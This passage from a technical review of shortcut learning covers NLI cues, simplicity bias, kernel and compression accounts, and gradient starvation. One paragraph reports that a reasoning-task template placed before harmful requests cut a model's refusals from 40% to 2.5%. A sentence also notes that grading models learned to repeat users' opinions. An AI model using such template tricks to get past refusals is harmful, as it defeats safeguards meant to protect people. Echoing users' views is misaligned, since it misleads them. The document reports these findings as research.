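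None of the five words most closely associated with contradiction in MNLI appears in more than 8% of the contradictions, so deleting a few words wouldn't fix the dataset. Gururangan and colleagues point out that discarding the easy examples can backfire. For example, removing every contradiction that contains "no" would make the word a sign of the other labels.

They also split the test sets by whether the classifier had been right. The best of three full NLI models scored 87.6% on the MNLI examples that the classifier could solve from the hypothesis and 64.1% on the others. Some of that gap may be because the second group is harder for other reasons. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) describes length, one of the cues in these datasets, as a shortcut in detecting fake news and sarcasm too, including in Urdu.

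Other shortcuts use both the premise and the hypothesis. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models assumed a premise implies any hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise. In the MNLI training set, 2,158 examples support this rule and 261 contradict it, so it is right 89% of the time when it applies. About half of the 261 have a negation only in the premise, so a model could keep the rule and handle these examples with a second crude rule about negation.

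McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. In half of them, the premise doesn't imply the hypothesis, so a model that treats shared words as a sign of implication gets those pairs wrong. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". They tested four models trained on the MNLI dataset, including BERT, which was then one of the best language models. All four were nearly always right when the premise implied the hypothesis. When it didn't, they mostly scored below 10%, while guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object.

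Other research had shown that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects, so the likely cause was the training data, which rarely required that ability. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to MNLI, increasing its size by about 8%, BERT did very well on the test. But it had partly learned the particular sentence types, and it still failed on some types that they left out of the added examples.

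### Sentence structure and subject

Instruction datasets for large language models often reuse a few sentence templates for each task, so the form of a question can indicate its subject. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied this by defining each template as a sequence of parts of speech. For example, "Where is Paris located?" is an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb. They fine-tuned the open OLMo-2 language models on facts about places, people, organisations and creative works, with a different template for each subject. They then asked the models for the same facts using another subject's template.

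| OLMo-2 model size (parameters) | Usual pattern | Another subject's pattern | Usual pattern, with key words replaced by antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.93 |

The models lost about half of their accuracy when the grammatical pattern changed, but hardly any when the pattern stayed the same and the words no longer made sense. The largest model lost as much as the smallest. In one of the paper's examples, a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but this isn't typical, because accuracy was only between 0.13 and 0.24 with random words in the usual pattern. The models therefore needed more than the grammar to answer correctly.

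The evidence for models already in use is weaker. Shaib and colleagues counted a template as familiar if GPT-4o had answered correctly with its original wording. On a sentiment task, the model's accuracy with reworded templates was 0.69 for familiar templates and 0.36 for the others. But a gap would probably appear even if the model hadn't linked grammar to subject, because a template that failed once is likely to fail again after a small change of wording. Shaib and colleagues also say they don't know whether GPT-4o was trained on these templates.

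They also report a security problem. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests, but only 2.5% when a template from a reasoning task preceded each request. The template asks the model to invent a question that the following text answers, so it changes the request's meaning as well as its form. When synonyms replaced the template's words but the grammatical pattern stayed the same, the model refused 35.7% of the requests, so the exact wording seems to have mattered much more than the sentence structure.

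### Larger models and broader pre-training

Collecting more data in the same way preserves the correlation, and Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large datasets contain systematic biases. DeGrave and colleagues tried two simpler models on COVID-19 scans, but their performance fell about as much at new hospitals. Janizek, one of the researchers, told Physics World that new architectures had a limited effect, whereas better data had a very large one.

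Large language models do much better than BERT on the old inference tests. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters in *Lost in Inference*. All did poorly on HANS without worked examples in the prompt, but with a few examples accuracy improved and the larger models did better. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers found almost no HANS text in the data they used to train two similar models. But the reported scores average the two halves of HANS, so they don't show how much of the remaining error comes from word overlap.

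Models that learn the task from MNLI can still learn the shortcut. In *UNMASK* (2026), a BERT model with standard training scored 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on the HANS pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer. The larger models may have avoided the shortcut partly because they learned to compare sentences by training on much more varied text.

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight current language models on sentences with every noun deleted and measured how much of each model's accuracy above chance remained. OLMo 3 32B, for example, kept 70% of this margin on MNLI (its accuracy fell from 89% to about 73%), even though many of the sentences no longer made sense to a human reader. They compared this with results on *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI, 2019), a dataset which has fewer cues because its annotators had to write hypotheses that fooled strong models.

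They also had two other language models write hypotheses for recent Wikipedia sentences, so that no tested model could have seen the examples. Some hypotheses followed MNLI's instructions, and others avoided the best-known cues. Volunteers checked the labels. The table shows the percentage of above-chance accuracy that five of the tested models kept without nouns.

| Model | MNLI | ANLI | New, MNLI style | New, without cues |
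|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 |
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 |

All eight models kept more of their performance on the new MNLI-style examples than on those without cues. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis instead removed every word except nouns and verbs, which also removed words such as "not" and "never", all seven models they tested this way kept more on the examples without cues. Current models can therefore use the old cues. Size made little difference, as the two OLMo models show. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, lost nearly as much performance on MNLI as on ANLI. But it showed the usual pattern on the new examples, so there is little reason to think that reasoning removes the shortcut.

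A model that can use a cue doesn't necessarily depend on it, since guessing "contradiction" from a "never" is sensible when half the words are missing. With complete sentences, the eight models scored 98–100% on the new MNLI-style examples and 93–98% on those without cues, a drop of at most five points for each model. On MNLI itself, OLMo 3 32B scored 93.6% on examples that a hypothesis-only classifier could solve and 87.4% on the rest, a gap of 6 points, compared with more than 23 for the best model in Gururangan and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is rough because the classifiers differ and OLMo had no special training on MNLI, but it suggests that models now depend on these cues much less.

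But fine-tuning on a dataset with a strong correlation can teach a pre-trained model a new shortcut. Shaib and colleagues taught OLMo-2 models to associate facts with sentence patterns, even though the models had already been trained on trillions of words. Matton and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained language models to grade mathematics, and the models learned to repeat the user's opinion.

A larger model can have more shortcuts because it has learned more facts about the world. The question "How tall is the refrigerator?" is meant to test whether a model can judge size from a picture, but a model that has learned the usual height of refrigerators can answer without the picture. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* reports that on MMMU, a test with questions about images, scores without the images rise with the size of the language model. On VSI-Bench they do not, probably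 because its shortcuts are patterns in the answers rather than facts about the world.

*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) describes the same problem in medicine. The researchers removed the images from 175 multiple-choice questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without them. GPT-5 and other models still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing. They may have remembered the published answers or favoured common diagnoses, but the test can't separate these explanations. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually refused to answer without the image.

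## What makes one feature easier to learn than another

Even a perfect optimiser would rely on a cue that matches the label more often than the core feature does, but networks also rely on cues that match the label equally often or less often. Researchers explain this by distinguishing a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In a photograph of a cow, the animal's shape may be more predictive, but the grass is more available because it covers more of the picture and a network can detect it by colour alone.

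### Two features, one of them amplified

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built artificial datasets in which they could set the two properties separately. Each example has a label, +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, z_s for the potential shortcut and z_c for the core feature. They drew each number from a bell curve centred above zero for the label +1 and equally far below zero for −1, so its sign usually matches the label. The further the centres are from zero, the more often the sign matches. Centres 1.28 standard deviations from zero give a predictivity of 90%, and centres 1.04 away give 85%.

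The network doesn't receive these two numbers directly. Its input is a list of 100 values,

x = α_s · w_s · z_s + α_c · w_c · z_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1, and α_s and α_c set how strongly each feature is amplified. Increasing α_s makes the shortcut a larger part of the input but no more informative. In other experiments, Hermann and colleagues buried the core feature instead, by passing it through several random nonlinear layers before adding it to the input. The information was still there, but the network had to undo those layers to recover it.

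Some use of the shortcut is justified in these datasets, because combining two imperfect features can be slightly more accurate than using one. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier. They tested both on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c and scored their reliance on a scale from −1 (only the core feature) to +1 (only the shortcut). The shortcut bias is the network's score minus the optimal classifier's. With predictivities of 90% and 85% and a correlation of 0.6 between z_s and z_c, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut. Amplification does not change how much the optimal classifier relies on each feature, since it can compensate with a smaller weight.

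The networks did not compensate fully. When both features had a predictivity of 90%, they relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature, and in one example the bias reached 0.53. Deeper networks had a larger bias. Networks with nonlinear units also had a larger bias than otherwise identical networks with linear units, and a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce the effect. Burying the core feature under more layers also increased the bias.

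Linear models showed little bias, but the test's design partly guarantees this. Hermann and colleagues trained their models to minimise squared error. For two equally common classes, the linear rule that minimises this error is also the optimal classifier they used for comparison, so a linear model will reach it with enough training.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, found that a linear model trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, was strongly biased toward a shortcut. Its 1,000 training examples had a core feature that was always right, a shortcut that was right 90% of the time and ten times as large, and 298 features of random noise. The model classified every training example correctly but scored below 40% when they reversed the shortcut's correlation with the label, worse than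 the 50% expected from guessing.

Because the shortcut was ten times as large, a weight of 0.1 on it changed the model's score as much as a weight of 1 on the core feature. Cross-entropy training on data like these tends towards the smallest weights that keep every example at a safe margin, which is the score for the correct label minus the score for the alternative. Here, the smallest such weights used the shortcut for the majority group and memorised the noise in the 100 or so exceptions. Hermann and colleagues' inputs contained no separate noise to memorise. A linear model can therefore avoid the shortcut, but being linear does not guarantee that it will.

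### Large objects and backgrounds

Hermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures of a circle and a square, whose colours represented the two hidden numbers. They now defined availability as the area of each shape. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on pictures in which both shapes were equally predictive, and the network's bias towards the circle grew as the circle got larger. When the circle was four times its original size, the network was biased towards it even when the square was more predictive.

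This could explain why image networks so often rely on the background, which usually fills more of a photograph than the object does. Hermann and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water. They kept the bird's predictivity at 99% and varied how often the background matched the bird. As the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy on mismatched images fell much more than an optimal classifier's would have. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and turning the background grey each improved accuracy on those images. Removing patches or colour also removes some information about the scene, so it may reduce the background's predictivity as well as its availability. Enlarging the bird is a cleaner test, although it also makes the bird easier to recognise.

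In network traffic, TCP sequence numbers are both highly predictive and highly available when the data are split by packet. Packet sizes and timing over a whole flow are less available because a model has to combine many packets to use them.

### Simple features displace complex ones

A feature can be easy to learn because of its size, but also because a simple rule connects it to the label. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to separate the classes as well as possible. Their simplest feature is linear, with positive values for one class and negative values for the other. Their more complex features, called slabs, have classes that alternate along a line. A three-slab feature has one class in the middle and the other on both sides,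 so the boundary needs two pieces. A five-slab feature needs four.

Shah and colleagues found an extreme form of simplicity bias in several kinds of network. They trained the networks on data with one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, each of which was enough to determine the label. Shuffling the linear feature among the examples lowered accuracy to chance, but shuffling all 49 slab features at once had no effect. The networks could learn the slab features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the linear feature. In a separate test with 249 complex features, a network still relied only on the linear one.

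They found the same pattern in images that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, even though one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

Simplicity bias can reduce accuracy on an ordinary test. Shah and colleagues made the linear feature right only 95% of the time and combined it with seven-slab features that were always right. Fully connected networks then scored about 95% on held-out data, because they ignored the seven-slab features. Without the linear feature, the same networks scored 100%. Extensive tuning of learning rates, batch sizes and other settings didn't solve the problem.

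"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" proves that a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with a linear feature, a three-slab feature (one class in the middle, the other on both sides) and noise, relies almost entirely on the linear feature. The weights on the slab feature barely move from their starting values. A likely reason is that the effects of the two outer slabs cancel out, so at first a small change to the slab feature's weight hardly reduces the loss.

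Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) studied more familiar features in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* In their method, WCST-ML (after a card-sorting test from psychology), several cues always change together in the training images, so any one of them is enough for perfect accuracy. For example, class 1 might contain only small red squares, class 2 medium green ellipses and class 3 large blue triangles. The test images combine the cues differently. A network shown a large red ellipse will answer 1 if it relies on colour, 2 if it relies on shape and 3 if it relies on size.

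Scimeca and colleagues tested three quite different architectures with colour, size, shape and orientation as the cues. All three relied mostly on colour. A fully connected network and a vision transformer used it almost exclusively, so their accuracy on the other cues was the 33% expected from guessing. A ResNet also used the other cues a little. In photographs of faces, the networks relied on ethnicity more than gender, and on gender more than age. If a label matched ethnicity and age equally well in the training data, a network would therefore tend to use ethnicity, which could make it discriminatory.

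To measure how complex each cue was, they looked for the smallest ResNet that could learn it. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This was also the order in which the ResNet preferred the cues. Their explanation is that many more settings of a network's weights produce simple functions than complex ones. In the theory they use, the probability that random weights produce a function f is at most roughly

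2^(−a·K(f) + b),

where K(f) is the length of the shortest description of the function, and a and b are constants that do not depend on it. When they started training near a solution based on shape, size or orientation but moved the weights far enough away, the network usually ended up using colour.

This explanation is slightly circular because it measures complexity with a ResNet, so it partly restates which cues are easy for a ResNet to learn. A network that works directly on pixel colours has an obvious advantage with colour. But the preference for colour appeared in all three architectures, so it isn't specific to ResNets.

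Researchers have not agreed on a single definition of simplicity. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists several, including the number of straight pieces, the number of parameters and how easily the feature can be read from an untrained network's output. Paren expects these definitions to mostly agree in practice. His experiments use parity, where the label depends on whether an odd or even number of certain bits are 1. The network has to discover which bits count, and knowing only some of their values doesn't help. Longer strings of bits therefore make a feature less available, and flipping some of the labels makes it less predictive.

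Paren compared Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, with simpler fully connected networks. The Transformers coped better with low predictivity but worse with low availability. His Transformers were about 35 times as large and had different training settings, so the architecture may not be the only cause of the difference. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) also found that Transformers learn some functions well from noisy inputs. For many other functions, the best rule for noisy inputs is simpler than the true function. In those cases, the Transformers learned a rule that did almost as well as possible on noisy data but was wrong on clean data.

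Simplicity bias can be weaker than in Shah and colleagues' experiments. When Paren's data contained two features, both architectures used the better one once they had at least 80,000 examples. With less data, several weak features could keep the networks from using a strong one. He combined five easy features that were each right 60% of the time with one harder feature that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both architectures could learn a perfect 16-bit feature by itself. When the weak features were present, they struggled to use even a perfect 10-bit feature, unless the weak ones were only two bits long. Competition from the weak features may not fully explain this, since they also added bits for the network to search through.

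### Why a network fits some patterns first

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) offers a mathematical account of availability. When gradient descent changes a network's weights to correct its output on one example, the outputs for other examples change too. The kernel measures how strongly two examples are linked in this way. For inputs x and x′, it is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where ∇f(x) lists how much the output for x would change if each weight increased slightly. If the two lists are similar, correcting one example also changes the other.

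A very wide network behaves like a kernel method, which predicts the label of a new example from its similarity to the training examples. Each weight moves so little during training that the kernel, which measures this similarity, hardly changes. Researchers can therefore work out in advance which patterns the network will fit quickly.

A pattern here means a set of outputs across the whole training set, such as high scores for every photograph with grass and low scores for every photograph with sand. If the photographs with grass are similar according to the kernel, correcting one helps to correct the others. Mathematically, the patterns are the kernel's eigenvectors, and each has an eigenvalue λ that measures this mutual reinforcement. For squared error, the share of the error that remains in a pattern after training time t is

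e^(−ηλt),

where η is the learning rate. Suppose one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another. By the time training has removed 99% of the error in the first pattern, it has removed only 37% of the error in the other.

Hermann and colleagues used the kernel to analyse a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. They found that this network, unlike a linear one, is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of α·μ, where α is the amplification and μ is the distance of the bell curve's centre from zero. A core feature with a predictivity of 90% has a μ of 1.28, compared with 1.04 for a shortcut with 85%. The formula therefore predicts that the network will be more sensitive to the shortcut once the shortcut's amplification is more than 1.24 times that of the core feature.

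This result shows the direction of the bias but little about its size. The two sensitivities differ only from the ninth derivative onwards, and the proof uses a simplified kernel and assumes that the examples of each class lie close together.

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) dropped the assumption that examples vary little within groups. They considered clustered training data in which most examples belong to clusters that share the shortcut. For a linear network, they proved that the directions of the large clusters correspond to the kernel's top eigenfunctions, the continuous equivalent of eigenvectors. The shortcut has a large eigenvalue because so many examples contain it.

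Suppose one cluster contains 95% of the examples and another 5%. Their centres are at right angles, each at distance 1 from zero, and the variance within each cluster is 0.1. In Lim and colleagues' formulas, the eigenvalues are 0.1 + 0.95 = 1.05 and 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, so the network learns the larger cluster's direction seven times as fast. The weights on the two directions still differ when training is complete: 0.95/1.05, or about 0.90, for the larger cluster and 0.05/0.15, or about 0.33, for the smaller. With a variance of 0.001, both weights would be close to 1.

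This also helps reconcile the two analyses of linear networks. Hermann and colleagues varied how much of the input each feature occupied and found no bias, while Lim and colleagues varied how many examples shared a feature and found a bias. Lim and colleagues' result also casts doubt on Puli and colleagues' proposal to prevent shortcuts by stopping margins from growing too large. When Lim and colleagues penalised large outputs very heavily, the decision boundary approached the one that squared error produces, which still favours the larger cluster. Large margins can contribute to shortcut learning, but they aren't its only cause.

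Lim and colleagues then measured availability in a pre-trained ResNet-18 as the alignment between a set of labels and the kernel's top eigenvectors. On Waterbirds and a dataset of celebrity faces, the shortcut labels were more available than the correct ones. When they added a patch to pictures of digits as a shortcut, larger patches were more available. The patch experiment is better evidence, because they had chosen the shortcut labels for the real datasets to match the trained network's predictions. Those labels were therefore likely to align with whatever the network had learned.

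The main weakness of the kernel account is that real networks are not infinitely wide. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) points out that their kernels change as they learn new features. In the paper's experiments with coloured digits, smaller batches reduced the network's reliance on colour. Adding random noise to the images increased it, probably because the noise obscured a digit's shape more than its colour. A feature's availability may therefore depend on the training settings as well as on the feature and the architecture. The paper's theory, which predicts the effect of batch size, assumes that the network contains separate parts for the shortcut and the core feature.

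### The cost of a rule and the cost of its errors

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the choice between features as a problem of data compression. Imagine that two people have the same photographs but only one has the labels. To send the labels in as few bits as possible, that person can first send a rule for predicting them and then the information needed to correct the rule's errors. The total cost for N examples is

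L(rule) + N · (average bits per label),

where L(rule) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule. The second cost depends on how well the rule predicts the labels. If it is never wrong, the labels cost nothing further. Marty and colleagues propose that a trained network tends to use whichever rule has the lowest total.

Suppose a shortcut costs 100 bits and is right 95% of the time. With two equally common labels, correcting it costs

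−0.95 · log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 · log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.286 bits per label.

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and is right 95% of the time, while a core rule takes 1,000 bits and is never wrong. Correcting the shortcut's errors takes about 0.286 bits per label, so the core rule gives the shorter total description after 900 / 0.286, or about 3,140, examples. If the shortcut is right 99.9% of the time, the corrections take 0.0114 bits per label, and the core rule gives the shorter description only after about 79,000 examples.

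| Training examples | Total bits, shortcut right 95% | Total bits, shortcut right 99.9% | Total bits, core rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 386 | 111 | 1,000 |
| 3,140 | 999 | 136 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 2,964 | 214 | 1,000 |
| 79,000 | 22,725 | 1,001 | 1,000 |

The number of exceptions needed for the two rules to take the same length to encode varies much less than the number of examples. It is about 157 when the shortcut holds for 95% of examples and about 79 when it holds for 99.9%. Rarer exceptions each take more bits to encode, so fewer are enough, but a developer has to collect many more examples to find them. If the shortcut has no exceptions in the training data, as with the COVID-19 scans from separate collections, it has no errors to encode, and the core rule never becomes as short as the shortcut.

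The theory also suggests why pre-training can help. A network that has already learned much of what the core rule requires needs fewer additional bits to describe it. If pre-training reduced the bits needed for the core rule in the example from 1,000 to 300, the rule would overtake the 95% shortcut after about 700 examples instead of 3,140. Pre-training could also shorten the shortcut's description, so the benefit depends on which rule's description it shortens more.

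Marty and colleagues had to estimate a neural network's description length from how quickly it learned. They trained networks on larger and larger samples in which only one feature was informative, and added up the extra prediction error before performance levelled off. A rule is simple by this measure if a network can learn it from few examples. The theory therefore takes the difficulty of each feature as given. It predicts which feature a network will use when both are present, but doesn't explain why a network learns colour more easily than shape.

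Experiments with coloured handwritten digits tested these predictions. The network had to decide whether a digit was at least 5. In one experiment, the digit's shape always predicted the correct answer, while its colour did so 75% of the time. The network used colour when it had little data and switched to shape when it had more, at about the point the theory predicted.

In a second experiment, more data eventually made the network less reliable. Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels, so the digit's shape predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time. The images came from two environments with opposite links between colour and label. Colour alone therefore did not help predict the label, but colour and environment together determined it exactly. A column of pixels at the edge of each image identified its environment by showing one of 50 patterns specific to that environment.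 To combine colour with environment, the network had to memorise all 100 patterns.

The network relied on shape when it had a moderate amount of data but switched to the patterns when it had more. The switch improved its predictions in the two training environments, but those predictions would fail in a new environment with different patterns. Assuming that the shape rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and the patterns take 5,000, the switch would come at about 6,600 examples, because the shape rule is right 85% of the time and correcting its errors takes 0.61 bits per label. Marty and colleagues conclude that there can be a range of dataset sizes in which the network learns the robust rule, while it uses a simple shortcut below that range and a complex one above it. Limiting the data can then protect against the complex shortcut, though a developer would have to know where the range ends.

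Across the experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This strongly supports the theory, but only for small fully connected networks and artificial images with clearly separate features. Even there, the networks switched features gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden switch. Features in real data also overlap, and a network may combine several of them.

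The compression account also assumes that training finds the most compact rule, but Paren's experiments show that it may not. He trained Transformers for 10,000 steps on data with an 18-bit parity feature that always predicted the label correctly. Models trained on 8,000 examples scored 76% on new data, but those trained on 80,000 did no better than guessing, even on the training examples, because learning was slower with more varied data. After 100,000 steps, the models with 80,000 examples scored 100%.

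## Why gradient descent learns the shortcut first and is slow to leave it

A network that can learn the core feature may still rely on the shortcut for most of its training. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how quickly the change would reduce the loss at that moment, and once the shortcut gets most examples right, there is little loss left to reduce. This effect can be large even in a model with only two weights.

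### Two features and two weights

Logistic regression is a linear model trained with cross-entropy. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and the input has two features. The core feature has size b and always equals b·y. The shortcut has size a and equals a·y with probability p and −a·y otherwise. The model multiplies the shortcut by a weight u and the core feature by a weight v, then adds the results. Its margin is bv + au on majority examples, where the shortcut agrees with the label, and bv − au on minority examples, where it disagrees.

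The loss on an example with margin m is ln(1 + e^(−m)), and the strength of that example's pull on the weights is

σ(−m) = 1 / (1 + e^m).

This is also the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. It is 1/2 when the model is undecided and close to 0 when the model is confidently right. Gradient descent on the average loss moves the two weights at the rates

du/dt = a · [p · σ(−bv − au) − (1 − p) · σ(−bv + au)]

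dv/dt = b · [p · σ(−bv − au) + (1 − p) · σ(−bv + au)].

The first term in each bracket comes from the majority group and the second from the minority group. The two groups pull the shortcut weight in opposite directions, but both increase the core weight.

When both weights are zero, every σ is 1/2, so the rates are a(2p − 1)/2 for the shortcut and b/2 for the core feature. With a = 10, b = 1 and p = 0.95, these are 4.5 and 0.5, so the shortcut weight grows nine times as fast as the core weight. Because the shortcut is also ten times as large, its contribution to the margin grows 90 times as fast.

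While the core weight is still near zero, the shortcut weight stops growing when the two groups' pulls cancel. This happens when p · σ(−au) = (1 − p) · σ(au), which gives

au = ln(p / (1 − p)).

For p = 0.95 this is ln 19, or about 2.9, the same log-odds that Matton and colleagues derived for the best possible use of a cue. The model now assigns a probability of 1 − p to the wrong label on majority examples and p on minority examples. The core weight therefore grows at a rate of b · [p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p] = 2p(1 − p)b, which is 4p(1 − p) times its starting rate. This factor is about 1/5 for p = 0.95 and 1/250 for p = 0.999.

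The last column of the table gives about how many steps the model takes to classify the minority examples correctly when a = 10, b = 1, the learning rate is 0.01 and each step uses the whole dataset.

| How often the shortcut is right | Margin at which it settles | Core gradient that remains | Steps until minority examples are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.9 | 19% | 2,400 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 4% | 16,000 |
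| 99.9% | 6.9 | 0.4% | 220,000 |

Without the shortcut, one step would be enough, since any positive core weight classifies every example correctly.

If the shortcut is always right, as with the COVID-19 scans from separate collections, no minority examples stop its weight from growing. The shortcut and core weights then grow in the fixed ratio a to b. With a = 10 and b = 1, the shortcut contributes 100 times as much to the margin as the core feature, however long training continues.

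### Why the shortcut fades so slowly

When the shortcut has exceptions, the two-weight model drops it in the limit, but only relative to the core feature. As the core weight grows, the shortcut's contribution au falls from ln(p/(1 − p)) and levels off at half that value, which is about 1.5 for p = 0.95. The core feature's contribution keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of the number of steps, because each increase reduces the error that drives the next one. In the example with p = 0.95, it takes more than 500 million steps for the core feature's contribution to reach ten times the shortcut's.

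Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the general result behind this. If some linear rule classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss produces weights of the form

w(t) = ŵ · ln t + ρ(t),

where t is the number of steps. The vector ŵ is the max-margin solution, the smallest set of weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1. For almost all datasets, the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded, so ŵ eventually dominates. In the two-weight model, ŵ uses only the core feature, because any weight on the shortcut would lower the margin of the minority examples. But the loss falls in proportion to 1/t, while the distance from the final direction falls only in proportion to 1/ln t. A model can therefore have a loss very close to zero and still be far from the solution it is approaching.

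Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed the same two-feature problem and proved that, after t steps, the ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the core feature's is at most proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)) / ln t. Halving this bound requires squaring the number of steps.

They also tested whether the slow fade occurs in neural networks. They made two copies of each training image, one in which an added shortcut matched the label and one in which it did not. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others 10 to 1. Duplication changes how much each group influences the weights, but not which rules fit the data or how large the margins are. Networks trained on the unbalanced version still relied more on the shortcut, both with handwritten digits and with CIFAR-10, a set of small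 colour photographs. This suggests that the course of training causes some of the reliance on shortcuts, even when the data would allow the network to end up without it.

### Gradient starvation

Researchers call this effect gradient starvation. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which used it to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) defined it more generally, saying that one feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a very wide network trained with cross-entropy when two features differ in strength and overlap slightly in the training examples.

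An experiment with two crescent-shaped groups of points illustrates the effect. When no straight line could separate the groups, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then moved the groups slightly apart, just enough for a straight line to separate them. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to some of the points. Longer training, several standard forms of regularisation and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary. The loss was already close to zero, so there was almost no gradient left for learning to use the vertical coordinate.

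Starvation can be useful when the dominant feature also works in deployment, because it keeps the network from learning weaker features that might only fit noise. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow. A network that follows the arrows makes no mistakes on the book, so training no longer pushes it to learn from the games. In their view, learning the arrows is harmful only because it keeps the network from learning chess.

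Their remedy, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty proportional to the square of the network's output. This discourages very confident predictions, so examples that the shortcut already classifies correctly continue to affect the weights. They tested it on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark and only 0.85% of the training images showed blond men. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40% to 83% and lowered average accuracy from 95% to 92%. Hair colour is visible in nearly all these pictures, so the ordinary network had probably failed to learn something that the data could have taught it. (The researchers had to tune four settings to get this result.)

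Their experiment with coloured digits is weaker evidence of starvation. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy from 24% to 68% on test images where the link between colour and label was reversed. But a quarter of the labels were wrong, so colour predicted the training labels 85% of the time and shape only 75%, and even a perfect optimiser would have led the network to rely more on colour than on shape.

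The penalised network also still used colour. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the reversed colours, it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network. But its predictions from colour were less confident, so the digits' shapes could outweigh the colour when both were present.

### Memorising the exceptions

In the two-weight model, minority examples keep increasing the core weight until the model classifies them correctly. A model with more weights can classify them correctly by memorising them instead, and then they no longer push it towards the core feature.

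For example, Puli and colleagues' linear model, which memorised noise in the exceptions, still relied on the shortcut after 50,000 passes through the data, when its training loss was about one billionth. It classified about 90% of new majority examples correctly but only about 30% of new minority examples. More training would not have solved the problem. Puli and colleagues proved that in such a model the max-margin solution itself can depend more on the shortcut than on the core feature. This requires a large enough shortcut, a minority of less than a tenth of the examples, and enough noise features relative to the number of minority examples.

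The proof constructs a set of weights that memorises the minority. It multiplies each minority example's noise values by the example's label and adds up the results to get the weights on the noise features. With d noise features, this raises each minority example's margin by an amount proportional to d, because the example's own noise is part of the sum. A majority example's margin changes randomly, and the typical size of the change grows only with √d. If d is large enough, the model can correct its errors on the minority with little effect on the majority. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples, as it did in the experiment.

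Cross-entropy lets a model rely on the shortcut because it does not require equal margins across training examples. Puli and colleagues proved that if there are fewer features than examples, a linear rule that gives every training example the same margin uses only the core feature. They therefore designed loss functions that increase again once a margin passes a threshold.

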